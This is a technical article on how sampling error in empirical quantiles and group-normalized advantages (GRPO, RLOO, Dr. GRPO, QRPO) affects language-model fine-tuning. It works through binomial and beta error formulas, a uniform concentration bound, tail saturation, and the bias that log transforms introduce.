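# Sampling error in quantile and group-normalized rewards, and its effect on fine-tuning

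## Scoring a response against a few samples

In fine-tuning, developers adjust a language model that can already write text toward responses they prefer. They give the model a prompt (a question or an instruction), let it write a response, and assign that response a number called the reward. Many methods convert the reward into a relative score before training on it. They compare the response with a few others to the same prompt, using for instance its rank among them or its distance from their average. The relative score therefore depends on which responses were sampled. Its sampling error is its difference from the population value, which is the score that infinitely many samples would give. Such errors may only slow training, or they may change which responses the training favours.

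### Rewards and the training objective

The reward usually comes from a reward model or a verifier. A reward model is a second neural network trained on human judgments. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual training method. Annotators pick the better of two responses to a prompt, and the network learns to score the preferred response higher. The training loss depends only on the gap between the two scores, so it doesn't fix a zero point. Adding 5 to every score for one prompt, and nothing for the next, doesn't change the loss.

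A verifier is a program that checks a response against a rule. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives a response to a mathematics question a reward of 1 if it contains the correct final answer and 0 otherwise. With pass-or-fail rewards, each prompt has a success rate p, the probability that the current model's response passes.

A model assigns a probability to every possible response, and researchers call this distribution its policy. Training starts from a fixed reference policy, π_ref, typically a model that has already learned to follow instructions. For a prompt x and responses y, the standard objective is the expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from that starting point:

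$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[R(x,y)\right]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\right)$$

The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence is the average, over the new policy's responses, of the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they become more different. The KL coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty on this divergence, so a small β permits large changes to the policy. Ahmadian and colleagues regard the penalty as crucial when the reward comes from a reward model, because without it the model's text loses coherence. Liu and colleagues set β to zero because a rule-based verifier, unlike a learned reward model, remains reliable when the new policy moves far from the old one.

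For β above zero the objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\left(\frac{R(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The normalizing constant Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y | x) exp(R(x,y)/β) over all responses, and it makes the new probabilities add up to one. If the reference policy gives two responses equal probability and β = 0.1, a reward higher by 0.1 makes one response about 2.7 times as likely as the other under the solution, and a reward higher by 1 makes it about 22,000 times as likely. Only the ratio R/β enters the formula, so multiplying a prompt's rewards by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten.

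A language model can give too many responses to list, so many methods approach the optimum by a policy gradient. They sample responses from the current model and compute, for each one, the direction to move the model's parameters to make that response more likely. Then they take a step along the average of these directions, weighting each by its response's reward. Subtracting a baseline from every reward doesn't change the step on average, provided that the baseline doesn't depend on the response being scored. This is because the probabilities of all responses must sum to one, so weighting every response equally produces no change on average. A well-chosen baseline makes the step vary less between batches. The reward minus its baseline is called the response's advantage.

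### Why raw rewards need a yardstick

The same raw reward can mean different things on different prompts. Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *InfAlign*, took ten random prompts from a dataset of conversations about helpfulness, scored 100 reference responses to each with a reward model, and plotted the scores against their ranks. The relation between score and rank varied from prompt to prompt. A single β therefore keeps the model near the reference model on prompts whose rewards vary little, and lets it move further on prompts whose rewards vary widely. Using ranks removes this problem. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, cite as an advantage of their method (QRPO) that β values become comparable across domains, whatever the original scale of the rewards.

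The rank in question is the response's position among responses from the reference policy. Its true quantile q is the probability that a fresh reference response to the same prompt scores no higher:

$$q(x,y)=\Pr_{y'\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)}\left[R(x,y')\le R(x,y)\right]$$

Since q is unknown, developers draw n reference samples y₁, …, yₙ and use the empirical quantile, the share of them that score no higher:

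$$\hat q(x,y)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\{R(x,y_j)\le R(x,y)\}$$

Matrenok and colleagues train on this number directly. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, start from its logarithm. They want the model to produce in one attempt what it would get by writing N responses and keeping the best, and the log-quantile is the reward whose optimum does that, apart from a small correction for ties. Balashankar and colleagues count a tie as half a win and allow a further transformation of the result. All these versions depend only on the order of the reward model's scores, so any strictly increasing rescaling of the scores leaves them unchanged.

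If no two responses tie, the true quantiles of reference responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1 on every prompt. Matrenok and colleagues use this to derive the normalizing constant exactly, as β(exp(1/β) − 1). They calculate that getting a usable estimate from raw rewards instead would take roughly 10⁴⁰ samples at β = 0.1 if the rewards followed a standard normal distribution. Some error remains with the exact formula, because the quantiles themselves have to be estimated from samples.

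That estimate is based on few samples. Balashankar and colleagues draw 100 per prompt, Sessa and colleagues draw 16 during training in their summarization experiment, and Matrenok and colleagues draw between 1 and 20. Matrenok and colleagues use a single reference sample on one of their two chat datasets, so the empirical quantile there can only be 0 or 1.

### Scoring a group against itself

Other methods drop the reference samples and compare the current model's responses with one another. Let μ and σ be the mean and standard deviation of the reward over all the responses that the current model might give to a prompt. The population value of the mean-centred advantage is R − μ, and that of the standardized advantage is (R − μ)/σ. In practice the model writes a group of G responses with rewards R₁, …, R_G, and the group's own statistics stand in for μ and σ:

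$$A_i^{\mathrm{centred}}=R_i-\bar R,\qquad A_i^{\mathrm{std}}=\frac{R_i-\bar R}{s},\qquad \bar R=\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G}R_j,\quad s=\sqrt{\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G}(R_j-\bar R)^2}$$

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm used to train the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero, uses the standardized form. If all G rewards are equal, the formula gives 0/0. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, then set the advantage to zero, so the group contributes no reward signal. With pass/fail rewards, the standard deviation measures how much the sampled answers disagree, as Bay and Yearick (2026) point out in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*. It is zero when all the answers pass or all fail, and largest when half pass.

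Liu and colleagues removed the division by s, along with a separate division by response length, and named the result Dr. GRPO. Its advantage is the mean-centred one. The REINFORCE Leave-One-Out method (RLOO), which Ahmadian and colleagues brought to language-model fine-tuning, compares each response with the mean of the other G − 1 only:

$$A_i^{\mathrm{LOO}}=R_i-\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\ne i}R_j=\frac{G}{G-1}\,A_i^{\mathrm{centred}}$$

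The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) derives the equality on the right. For G = 8 the factor is 8/7 for every response and every prompt, so a small change in the learning rate compensates for it. Whether to leave the response out of its own baseline therefore matters much less than whether to divide by s.

GRPO tends to use more responses per prompt than older reinforcement-learning methods because, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, its advantage consists entirely of a comparison with other responses to the same prompt. The number is still small, and eight is a common choice. *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?* (2026) uses eight for models that call external software, and *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO* (2026) uses eight for models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. An example configuration for reasoning models in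 Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* uses 16. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) compares group sizes from 4 to 128 under a fixed budget of 1,024 samples, so a larger group means a smaller batch.

### One response, two draws

Suppose that a reward model gives a response 2.6. Training has only just begun, so the current model and the reference policy are the same, and the rewards of their responses to this prompt follow a normal distribution with mean 2.0 and standard deviation 0.8. The developers know none of this. They draw eight other responses and find these rewards:

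Draw A: 0.7, 1.2, 1.5, 1.9, 2.1, 2.4, 2.9, 3.3

Six of the eight are no higher than 2.6, so the empirical quantile is 6/8 = 0.75. For the group methods the response joins the eight to make a group of nine, with mean 2.07 and standard deviation 0.79. Its mean-centred advantage is 2.6 − 2.07 = 0.53, and its standardized advantage is 0.53/0.79 = 0.68. On another day the same prompt might have produced this:

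Draw B: 0.9, 1.6, 2.0, 2.3, 2.7, 2.8, 3.0, 3.5

The response has not changed and neither has its reward, but its scores drop by a third or more:

| Score of the response | Draw A | Draw B | Infinitely many samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| Leave-one-out advantage | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| Mean-centred advantage | 0.53 | 0.22 | 0.60 |
| Standardized advantage | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.75 |

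Draw B is unlucky but not extraordinary. This response scores 0.50 or lower in about one draw in twelve, even though it beats more than three quarters of the reference policy's responses.

### Noise, finite-sample bias and population effects

The gaps in the table have different causes, and it matters for training which cause is at work.

The only error in the empirical quantile is noise, meaning error that averages out over repeated draws. Each reference sample scores no higher than the response with probability q, so over many draws the share of samples that do so averages q, here 0.77. For a single prompt, the error averages out only with new draws. Group methods provide them because the model writes a new group every time a prompt comes up. Balashankar and colleagues, and Matrenok and colleagues in the offline version of their method, draw the reference samples once, before training.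 A prompt that gets Draw B keeps it throughout training, so its error can cancel only against the errors of other prompts.

Finite-sample bias is error that remains after averaging over many draws but shrinks as n or G grows. The mean-centred advantage in the example averages 0.53 over many draws of eight, not 0.60, because the response pulls the group mean toward its own reward. In a group of 100 the average would be 0.594. This bias is harmless, since it is only the constant factor that separates Dr. GRPO from RLOO, but other biases are not. Vojnovic and Yun show that in a group of two, the standardized advantage is always +1 for the better response and −1 for the worse one, so a lead of 0.01 counts as much as a lead of 10. The size of the lead affects the score only in larger groups. More generally, the average of a logarithm or reciprocal is not the logarithm or reciprocal of the average,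 so a method that takes the logarithm of a noisy quantile, or divides by a noisy standard deviation, turns part of its noise into bias.

A population effect comes from the normalization itself, so unlike sampling error it remains with infinitely many samples. In the example, the standardized advantage tends to 0.75 and the mean-centred one to 0.60, because standardizing also divides by 0.8. With pass/fail rewards, σ equals √(p(1 − p)), where p is the success rate. This is 0.5 on a prompt with a success rate of one half and about 0.1 where the success rate is 1 per cent, so dividing by σ doubles the advantages on the first prompt and multiplies those on the second by about ten. Liu and colleagues call this extra weight on very hard and very easy questions a "difficulty bias". It is a bias in the objective rather than a bias of estimation, since it is fully present even when the estimate is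 perfect. Quantile rewards also have population effects. Where the reference policy's rewards are dense, a small gain in reward moves the quantile a long way, while far out in the tail a large gain hardly moves it.

*SocialRL* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning for multi-turn conversation, contains a theorem that separates the last two causes for GRPO. For a fixed prompt, as G grows, the update approaches the ordinary policy gradient multiplied by 1/σ, and the discrepancy left after removing that factor is of order 1/G. The factor 1/σ is the population effect, and the remaining discrepancy is finite-sample bias. On a single prompt, 1/σ changes only the length of the step, but training averages over many prompts with different σ, so the direction of the combined step changes too. Dividing by the group's standard deviation therefore reweights the prompts, adds a bias that depends on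 G, and makes each update noisier or quieter depending on the responses drawn. Comparing GRPO with Dr. GRPO at a single group size cannot separate these three effects.

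## How far an empirical quantile lies from the true one

An empirical quantile is a proportion, like the share of people in a small poll who favour a candidate, and its error follows the same mathematics. Take a response with true quantile q. Each reference sample scores no higher than this response with probability q, and the samples are independent of one another. The number K of samples that score no higher therefore has a binomial distribution:

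$$K\sim\mathrm{Binomial}(n,q),\qquad \Pr[K=k]=\binom{n}{k}q^k(1-q)^{n-k},\qquad \hat q=\frac{K}{n}$$

K has mean nq and variance nq(1 − q). Dividing by n gives the mean and standard deviation of the empirical quantile, which Matrenok and colleagues derive in the same way:

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat q]=q,\qquad \mathrm{SD}(\hat q)=\sqrt{\frac{q(1-q)}{n}}$$

The response with reward 2.6 in the earlier example has a true quantile of q = 0.77. With eight reference samples, its empirical quantile is 0.75 in 31 per cent of draws, 0.875 in 30 per cent, 0.625 in 18 per cent, 1 in 13 per cent, and 0.5 or lower in the remaining 8 per cent. The standard deviation of the empirical quantile is 0.15. It is never exactly 0.77, because with eight samples it can take only nine values, the multiples of 1/8 from 0 to 1.

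These formulas depend only on n and q, not on the shape of the reward distribution, so the same calculation works for every prompt and reward model. The standard deviation is largest at q = 0.5, where it equals 1/(2√n), and shrinks as q approaches 0 or 1. In one preference dataset on which Matrenok and colleagues trained, the preferred responses had an average quantile of about 0.91 and the rejected ones about 0.45. With a single reference sample, the standard deviation is 0.29 for a response at 0.91 and 0.50 for one at 0.45. Halving either standard deviation takes four times as many samples.

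### Where the reference samples fall

The binomial law applies when one response is fixed and the samples vary. Knowing where the samples themselves fall on the scale of true quantiles is also useful, but it requires continuous rewards, so that no two responses tie.

A fresh reference response has a 30 per cent chance of landing among the lowest 30 per cent of reference responses, since the reference policy's own probabilities define what the lowest 30 per cent is. The same holds for any other share α. Let r_α be the reward below which a share α of reference responses falls. A response has a quantile of at most α exactly when its reward is at most r_α, so

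$$\Pr_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[q(x,y)\le\alpha\right]=\Pr_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[R(x,y)\le r_\alpha\right]=\alpha$$

The true quantiles of n reference samples are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 for any reward model.

Now sort the samples by reward, and let U₍ₖ₎ be the true quantile of the k-th smallest, the k-th order statistic. It is at most u exactly when at least k of the n samples have quantiles of at most u. The number of such samples is Binomial(n, u), which gives

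$$\Pr[U_{(k)}\le u]=\sum_{j=k}^{n}\binom{n}{j}u^j(1-u)^{n-j}$$

Differentiating with respect to u gives a density proportional to u^(k−1)(1 − u)^(n−k), the density of a beta distribution:

$$U_{(k)}\sim\mathrm{Beta}(k,\,n+1-k),\qquad \mathbb{E}[U_{(k)}]=\frac{k}{n+1},\qquad \mathrm{Var}(U_{(k)})=\frac{k(n+1-k)}{(n+1)^2(n+2)}$$

On average, n samples divide the quantile scale into n + 1 equal pieces, but in any one draw the pieces are quite unequal. The fourth smallest of eight samples has a mean quantile of 0.44, with a standard deviation of 0.16. In Draw B of the earlier example, that sample had a reward of 2.3 and a true quantile of 0.65, which is why a response with a slightly higher reward scored only 0.50. The largest of eight samples has a mean quantile of 0.89, but in one draw out of twenty its quantile is below 0.69.

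Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, use these means to calculate exactly what a finite sample costs. Their selection rule draws N responses from a reference model and returns one at random from the k with the highest rewards. The win rate of the result, meaning its chance of beating a fresh reference response according to the same reward model, equals its average true quantile. The mean quantiles of the top k samples rise in equal steps from (N − k + 1)/(N + 1) to N/(N + 1), so their average lies halfway between those two values:

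$$\text{win rate}=\frac{2N-k+1}{2(N+1)}$$

The best of eight samples beats another random sample 89 per cent of the time. A policy that knew the true cut-off for the top eighth, and sampled only above it, would win 94 per cent of the time. The five-point gap comes from estimating the cut-off from samples. Sriraman and Block prove that this loss shrinks at least as fast as 1/N, where N is the number of samples. With 80 samples, choosing at random from the top ten wins 93 per cent of the time.

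The beta distribution also describes what a response's score implies about its true quantile. If the response comes from the reference policy, its quantile is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1 before any comparison. After k of n samples have scored no higher, its quantile follows a Beta(k + 1, n + 1 − k) distribution with mean (k + 1)/(n + 2). Reference responses that beat all eight samples therefore have an average true quantile of 0.90, and those that beat none have an average of 0.10. The empirical quantile is still unbiased, because its errors for any fixed response average out over repeated draws, but some responses score 1 only because the samples drawn happened to be weak. The 0.90 average doesn't apply to responses from a stronger model, whose true quantiles are concentrated toward 1.

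### A bound for every response at once

During training a model can write a great many responses to one prompt, and the same n samples may judge all of them. A statement about one response, chosen in advance, doesn't limit the error on whichever response has the worst score. In 1956 Aryeh Dvoretzky, Jack Kiefer and Jacob Wolfowitz proved a bound on this largest error, with an unspecified constant in front. Pascal Massart showed in 1990 that the constant can be 2:

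$$\Pr\left[\sup_{y}\left|\hat q(x,y)-q(x,y)\right|>\varepsilon\right]\le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

Setting the right-hand side to δ and solving for ε gives a margin of √(log(2/δ)/(2n)). *Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means* (2025) presents this result as a confidence band. Plotted against reward, the empirical quantile is a step function that rises by 1/n at each sample. The band extends above and below this function by the margin, and it contains the whole true curve with probability at least 1 − δ.

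For a single response, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of a proportion, has the same right-hand side. Covering infinitely many responses thus costs nothing extra by this measure. The argument in *A short proof of the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz–Massart inequality* (2024) makes this less surprising. For a reward threshold t, let F(t) be the probability that a reference response scores at most t, and K(t) the number of samples that do. For any λ ≥ 0, define

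$$M(t)=\frac{1}{(1+\lambda)^n}\left(1+\frac{\lambda}{F(t)}\right)^{K(t)}$$

Since K(t) is binomial, M(t) has mean 1 at every threshold. It is also a martingale as t decreases from the top of the scale, meaning that its expected value at any lower threshold, given the samples already passed, equals its current value. By Doob's maximal inequality, a non-negative martingale with mean 1 has a chance of at most δ of ever reaching 1/δ. If K(t) were far too high at any threshold, M(t) would be very large there for a suitable λ, so a single application of the inequality bounds the chance of this happening anywhere on the scale. The rest of the proof chooses λ and converts the bound into a statement about ε. The same argument with the order of the rewards reversed handles counts that are too low.

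Balashankar and colleagues apply the inequality to language models in a lemma. For a given prompt with n stored reference samples, with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$\max_{y}\left|\hat q(x,y)-q(x,y)\right|\le\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

The maximum is over every possible response, including those that the reference policy almost never generates. The bound also holds under their rule that a tie counts as half a win. The score is then the average of the share of samples at or below the response and the share strictly below it, and the same bound applies to each share and therefore to their average.

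The table compares this margin at 95 per cent confidence with the error on single responses. Its fourth column gives the root-mean-square error for responses drawn from the reference policy, which is √(1/(6n)) because q(1 − q)/n averages to 1/(6n) over uniform q.

| Reference samples n | SD at q = 0.5 | SD at q = 0.9 | Typical error, reference responses | 95% margin, all responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
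| 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.41 | above 1 |
| 8 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.48 |
| 20 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| 738 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

With one sample, the margin is wider than the whole scale, so the lemma gives no information. With eight samples, a score of 0.5 could correspond to almost any true quantile. A margin of 0.05 requires about 740 samples per prompt, more than seven times the 100 that Balashankar and colleagues draw. A tighter inequality would help little, since the exact 95 per cent margin for eight samples and continuous rewards is still about 0.45.

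The lemma also applies to only one prompt at a time. At 95 per cent confidence, a training set of 10,000 prompts could contain 500 on which the error for some response exceeds the margin. With 100 samples per prompt, covering all 10,000 prompts at once widens the margin from 0.14 to 0.25.

### Which error matters for training

For the size of a typical training error, the relevant columns are those for single responses. A training step adds up the contributions of many responses, so one badly scored response has limited weight. Matrenok and colleagues fit the model by least squares, and the contribution of a response to their update is proportional to

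$$\left(\hat q(x,y)-\beta\log Z-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

where π_θ is the model being trained, ∇_θ log π_θ is the direction that makes the response more likely, and Z is the normalizing constant β(exp(1/β) − 1). The empirical quantile enters without a square, logarithm or exponential. Its error therefore leaves the step unchanged on average over draws of the reference samples, and only makes it more variable. (Methods that first transform the quantile lose this property.)

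The same expression shows when the noise is large enough to move a response's probability in the wrong direction. At the start of training the model equals the reference policy, so the last term in the bracket is zero. A response then becomes more likely only if its quantile exceeds β log Z, which Matrenok and colleagues calculate as 0.77 for β = 0.1 and 0.95 for β = 0.01. At β = 0.1, a response with a true quantile of 0.6 should therefore become less likely. With eight reference samples, however, its empirical quantile is 0.875 or 1 in 11 per cent of draws, and the update makes it more likely instead. With 20 samples this happens in 5 per cent of draws, and with 100 in fewer than one in a thousand.

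The margin for all responses is relevant because training selects. The model moves toward responses with high empirical quantiles, and which responses those are depends partly on the samples. An error formula for a response fixed in advance doesn't apply to a response that training reached because of its lucky score. The uniform bound does apply. If no score is off by more than ε, then the average score of any policy is off by at most ε. Write J for the true objective, including the KL penalty, and Ĵ for the objective with empirical quantiles. If π* maximizes J and π̂ maximizes Ĵ, then

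$$J(\hat\pi)\ \ge\ \hat J(\hat\pi)-\varepsilon\ \ge\ \hat J(\pi^*)-\varepsilon\ \ge\ J(\pi^*)-2\varepsilon$$

With 100 samples, this guarantees a loss of at most 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1. The lemma proves that the empirical objective approaches the true one as n grows, but its bound is too loose at the sample sizes in use to explain why training succeeds. The relationship between the errors on different responses explains this better.

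### Errors shared within a prompt

The empirical quantile never reverses the order of two responses to the same prompt. If response y has at least as high a reward as response z, then every reference response that scores no higher than z also scores no higher than y. The empirical quantile of y is therefore at least as large as that of z, whichever reference responses are drawn. Balashankar and colleagues compare y and z against one reference response at a time to prove that the true quantile preserves order, and the same argument applies to a finite sample.

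A small sample can still give two responses with different rewards the same score, or get the gap between their scores wrong. In Draw A of the earlier example, every reward from 2.4 to just under 2.9 scores 0.75, although the true quantiles run from 0.69 to 0.87. In Draw B, rewards of 2.6 and 2.8 score 0.50 and 0.75, although their true quantiles are 0.77 and 0.84. Sampling error can't make training score a worse response above a better one on the same prompt, as the reward model judges them, but it does change how strongly training prefers the better one. The effect is large when β is small. At β = 0.1, overstating the gap by 0.1 multiplies the better response's probability relative to the worse one's by 2.7 at the optimum.

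Gaps are nevertheless more accurate than the separate scores suggest. The difference between two empirical quantiles is the share of reference samples that fall between the two responses. If the true gap is d, the number of such samples is Binomial(n, d), and the estimated gap has standard deviation √(d(1 − d)/n). For responses at 0.45 and 0.55 with eight samples, this is 0.11. With a separate set of eight samples for each response, it would be 0.25. Common samples help because an unusually strong draw lowers both scores and an unusually weak one raises both. For q₁ ≤ q₂ the covariance of the two errors is

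$$\mathrm{Cov}(\hat q_1,\hat q_2)=\frac{q_1(1-q_2)}{n}$$

which here amounts to a correlation of 0.82.

Whether the common part of the error affects training depends on the method. Adding the same amount to all scores for a prompt doesn't change the exact solution of the KL-penalized objective, because the normalizing constant absorbs it. A policy gradient that subtracts the prompt's average score also removes it. The common error remains in the least-squares method of Matrenok and colleagues, which compares each quantile with a threshold that is the same for every prompt. If the reference samples for a prompt happen to be strong, the scores of all training responses to that prompt tend to be too low, and the updates push all their probabilities down.

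Empirical quantiles preserve the order of responses within a prompt, but not necessarily across prompts. Different prompts have different reference samples, so a response with a true quantile of 0.6 on one prompt can get a higher empirical quantile than a response with a true quantile of 0.8 on another.

### Stored samples and fresh groups

Developers can store reference samples and reuse them throughout training because the reference policy doesn't change. Group methods sample from the current model, so their samples go out of date as training updates it.

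Reusing stored samples saves computation, but it also repeats their sampling error. Suppose a prompt comes up four times in training, with 20 samples used each time. If the samples are new each time, the average error for a given response has the same standard deviation as with 80 samples, which is half that with 20. If they are stored, the error is the same all four times, so averaging does not reduce it.

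Stored errors can then cancel only across prompts. Averaging over m prompts reduces their standard deviation by a factor of √m, which helps to the extent that the model learns general habits from many prompts. A model trained on the same prompts often enough may also learn the scores of individual responses, including their errors.

Balashankar and colleagues compared their method, which stores samples, with GRPO, which draws fresh groups. They gave both methods 100 samples per prompt, trained GRPO for two epochs to equalize the number of scored responses, and generated GRPO's groups from a fixed policy. The two methods reached comparable win rates against the reference model. When each model wrote four responses and the reward model picked the best, the method with stored samples did better. That is weak evidence about storage, because only that method's rewards had been transformed specifically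 for picking the best of several responses. The comparable win rates suggest that storage does little harm at n = 100. But with that many samples the standard deviation of the empirical quantile is at most 0.05, so there was little error for storage to preserve, and the two methods also normalize rewards differently. The experiment therefore doesn't show what happens with one to 20 stored samples.

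### When the response is one of its own reference samples

All of the above assumes that the response is separate from the samples that judge it. Matrenok and colleagues point out that developers can reuse reference responses as training data, which saves generating new ones. A reused response then belongs to its own yardstick. It always scores no higher than itself, so it contributes one certain success to the count, and only the other n − 1 samples are random:

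$$\mathbb{E}[\hat q]=\frac{1+(n-1)q}{n}=q+\frac{1-q}{n}$$

The empirical quantile is now biased upward, most strongly for poor responses. With eight samples, a response whose true quantile is 0.77 gets an empirical quantile of 0.80 on average, and one whose true quantile is 0.10 gets 0.21. With one sample, the empirical quantile is always 1, whatever the response's quality.

At β = 0.1, the least-squares method should initially raise the probability of the top 23 per cent of reference responses. With three reference samples, the number Matrenok and colleagues chose for one of their two chat datasets, a response must score 1 to pass the threshold of 0.77. If the response is not one of the three samples, it must be the best of four, so 25 per cent of reference responses pass. If it is one of the three, it need only be the best of three, and 33 per cent pass.

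Leaving the response out of the count removes the bias at the cost of one sample. The two versions are related exactly:

$$\hat q_{\mathrm{included}}=\frac{1}{n}+\frac{n-1}{n}\,\hat q_{\mathrm{left\ out}}$$

Including the response therefore multiplies every score by (n − 1)/n and adds 1/n. Subtracting a prompt's average score cancels the added constant, and a slightly smaller β compensates for the scaling. If the threshold is fixed, as in the least-squares method, the constant remains, and training raises the probability of too many responses.

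## Tail errors and transformed quantile rewards

With eight reference samples, the standard deviation of an empirical quantile is 0.18 for a median response and only 0.04 for a response at 0.99. The tails still cause most of the problems. Near the top, the differences between responses shrink faster than the error does. Many methods also take a logarithm or an exponential of the quantile, or divide it by a small β, which magnifies errors.

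### Saturation

A response with true quantile q gets a perfect score of 1 when all n reference samples score no higher. This happens with probability qⁿ:

| Reference samples n | q = 0.90 | q = 0.95 | q = 0.99 | q = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.999 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.97 | 0.997 |
| 8 | 0.43 | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.992 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| 100 | below 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.37 | 0.90 |

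With eight samples, a very good response at the 0.95 quantile gets a perfect score about two-thirds of the time, and an exceptional one at the 0.99 quantile gets it more than 90% of the time. The two get the same score whenever no sample falls between them, which has probability 0.96⁸ = 0.72. Matrenok and colleagues say their method has a related limitation, because quantiles become less informative once the model improves far beyond the reference policy.

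Saturation reduces resolution within one draw but doesn't bias the score. Over many draws, the two responses still average 0.95 and 0.99 because the weaker one misses the perfect score more often. A method that redraws its samples can therefore learn the difference, as can a model that generalizes across many prompts, but a model that fits each prompt's stored scores exactly cannot.

The cost in that last case follows from the order statistics. When β is very small, the optimum for stored scores is the reference policy restricted to responses that beat every stored sample. The best of n samples has a mean quantile of n/(n + 1), and the responses above it are spread evenly between its quantile and 1. The average true quantile of the resulting policy is

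$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{n}{n+1}+1\right)=\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}$$

This average is 0.75 with one sample, 0.88 with three and 0.94 with eight, and lowering β cannot raise it. With exact quantiles, the optimum reaches an average of about 1 − β, which is 0.99 at β = 0.01.

### Relative error in the tail

Near the top, the useful quantity is 1 − q, the share of reference responses that are better. Its estimate has the same standard deviation as the empirical quantile, but that error is now large compared with the quantity itself:

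$$\frac{\mathrm{SD}(1-\hat q)}{1-q}=\sqrt{\frac{q}{n(1-q)}}$$

With 100 samples, the relative error is 10 per cent at the median, 44 per cent at q = 0.95 and 99 per cent at q = 0.99. A relative error of 20 per cent requires 25 samples at the median, 475 at 0.95 and 2,475 at 0.99. The error depends mainly on the expected number of samples above the response, n(1 − q), which at q = 0.99 is only one even with 100 samples.

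Training moves the model into the upper tail. At the optimum for the quantile reward, the density of a response's quantile q is proportional to exp(q/β), so 1 − q averages about β. A developer who chooses β = 0.01 therefore targets responses around the 99th percentile, and needs well over 100 samples per prompt to tell them apart.

The uniform bound of the previous section is a poor guide here, because it allows the same margin everywhere. Bernstein's inequality takes the smaller variance in the tails into account. For a response fixed in advance,

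$$\Pr\left[|\hat q-q|\ge\varepsilon\right]\le 2\exp\left(-\frac{n\varepsilon^2}{2q(1-q)+2\varepsilon/3}\right)$$

At q = 0.99 and n = 100, this gives a 95 per cent margin of 0.042, compared with 0.136 from the uniform bound. The smaller margin is still about four times 1 − q.

For a perfect score, the binomial law gives an exact lower confidence bound on q. If q were below 0.05^(1/n), the response would beat all n samples less than 5 per cent of the time, so a perfect score shows, with 95 per cent confidence, only that q is at least 0.05^(1/n). This bound is 0.05 for one sample, 0.37 for three, 0.69 for eight and 0.97 for 100.

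### How a transformation turns noise into bias

The empirical quantile is unbiased, but a curved function of it is not. For a smooth function f and a reasonably large n, a Taylor expansion gives

$$\mathbb{E}[f(\hat q)]-f(q)\approx\frac{f''(q)\,q(1-q)}{2n},\qquad \mathrm{SD}(f(\hat q))\approx|f'(q)|\sqrt{\frac{q(1-q)}{n}}$$

The bias is negative for a concave function such as the logarithm and positive for a convex one such as the exponential. *Beyond Expectation* (2026), which studies reinforcement learning with an exponential utility, derives a bias of order 1/m for an algorithm that takes the logarithm of an average of m samples. The paper's convergence guarantee for that version of the algorithm requires m to grow without limit during training.

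With a fixed number of samples, no score computed from the count K can remove the bias for every response. The score's average over draws is a polynomial in q of degree at most n, and logarithms and exponentials are not polynomials.

A transformation can affect the error much more than it affects the population's optimal policy. Matrenok and colleagues show that for small β the optimal policy is nearly the same for every smooth, strictly increasing transformation with a finite value and a positive slope at q = 1, provided β is rescaled by that slope. The choice among such transformations then mainly affects how training proceeds and how it handles errors.

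### The logarithm

For the log-quantile, the reward that trains a model to imitate the best of N responses (best-of-N distillation), the approximation gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\log\hat q]-\log q\approx-\frac{1-q}{2nq},\qquad \mathrm{SD}(\log\hat q)\approx\sqrt{\frac{1-q}{nq}}$$

With 16 samples, the bias is −0.003 at q = 0.9, −0.03 at the median and about −0.13 at q = 0.2, where the standard deviation is 0.5. The logarithm is also steepest at low quantiles. Sessa and colleagues observe that its concavity encourages the model to avoid bad responses more than to produce good ones, so the reward depends most on low quantiles, where the estimate is least accurate. *How Fast Should a Model Commit to Supervision?* (2026) studies a family of losses that includes the log-likelihood, and estimates the probability P of a correct answer from M samples. For the log-likelihood, the leading bias of the gradient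 is of order 1/(MP), so it is also worst on the hardest examples, where P is smallest.

The approximation fails when the empirical quantile can be zero, because log 0 is minus infinity. A response beats none of the samples with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, which is 0.19 for q = 0.1 and 16 samples. At the start of training, when the model equals the reference policy, one response in n + 1 beats none of its samples, on average. The average of log q̂ is therefore minus infinity for every response with q below 1, so the formula above describes only draws in which the response beats at least one sample.

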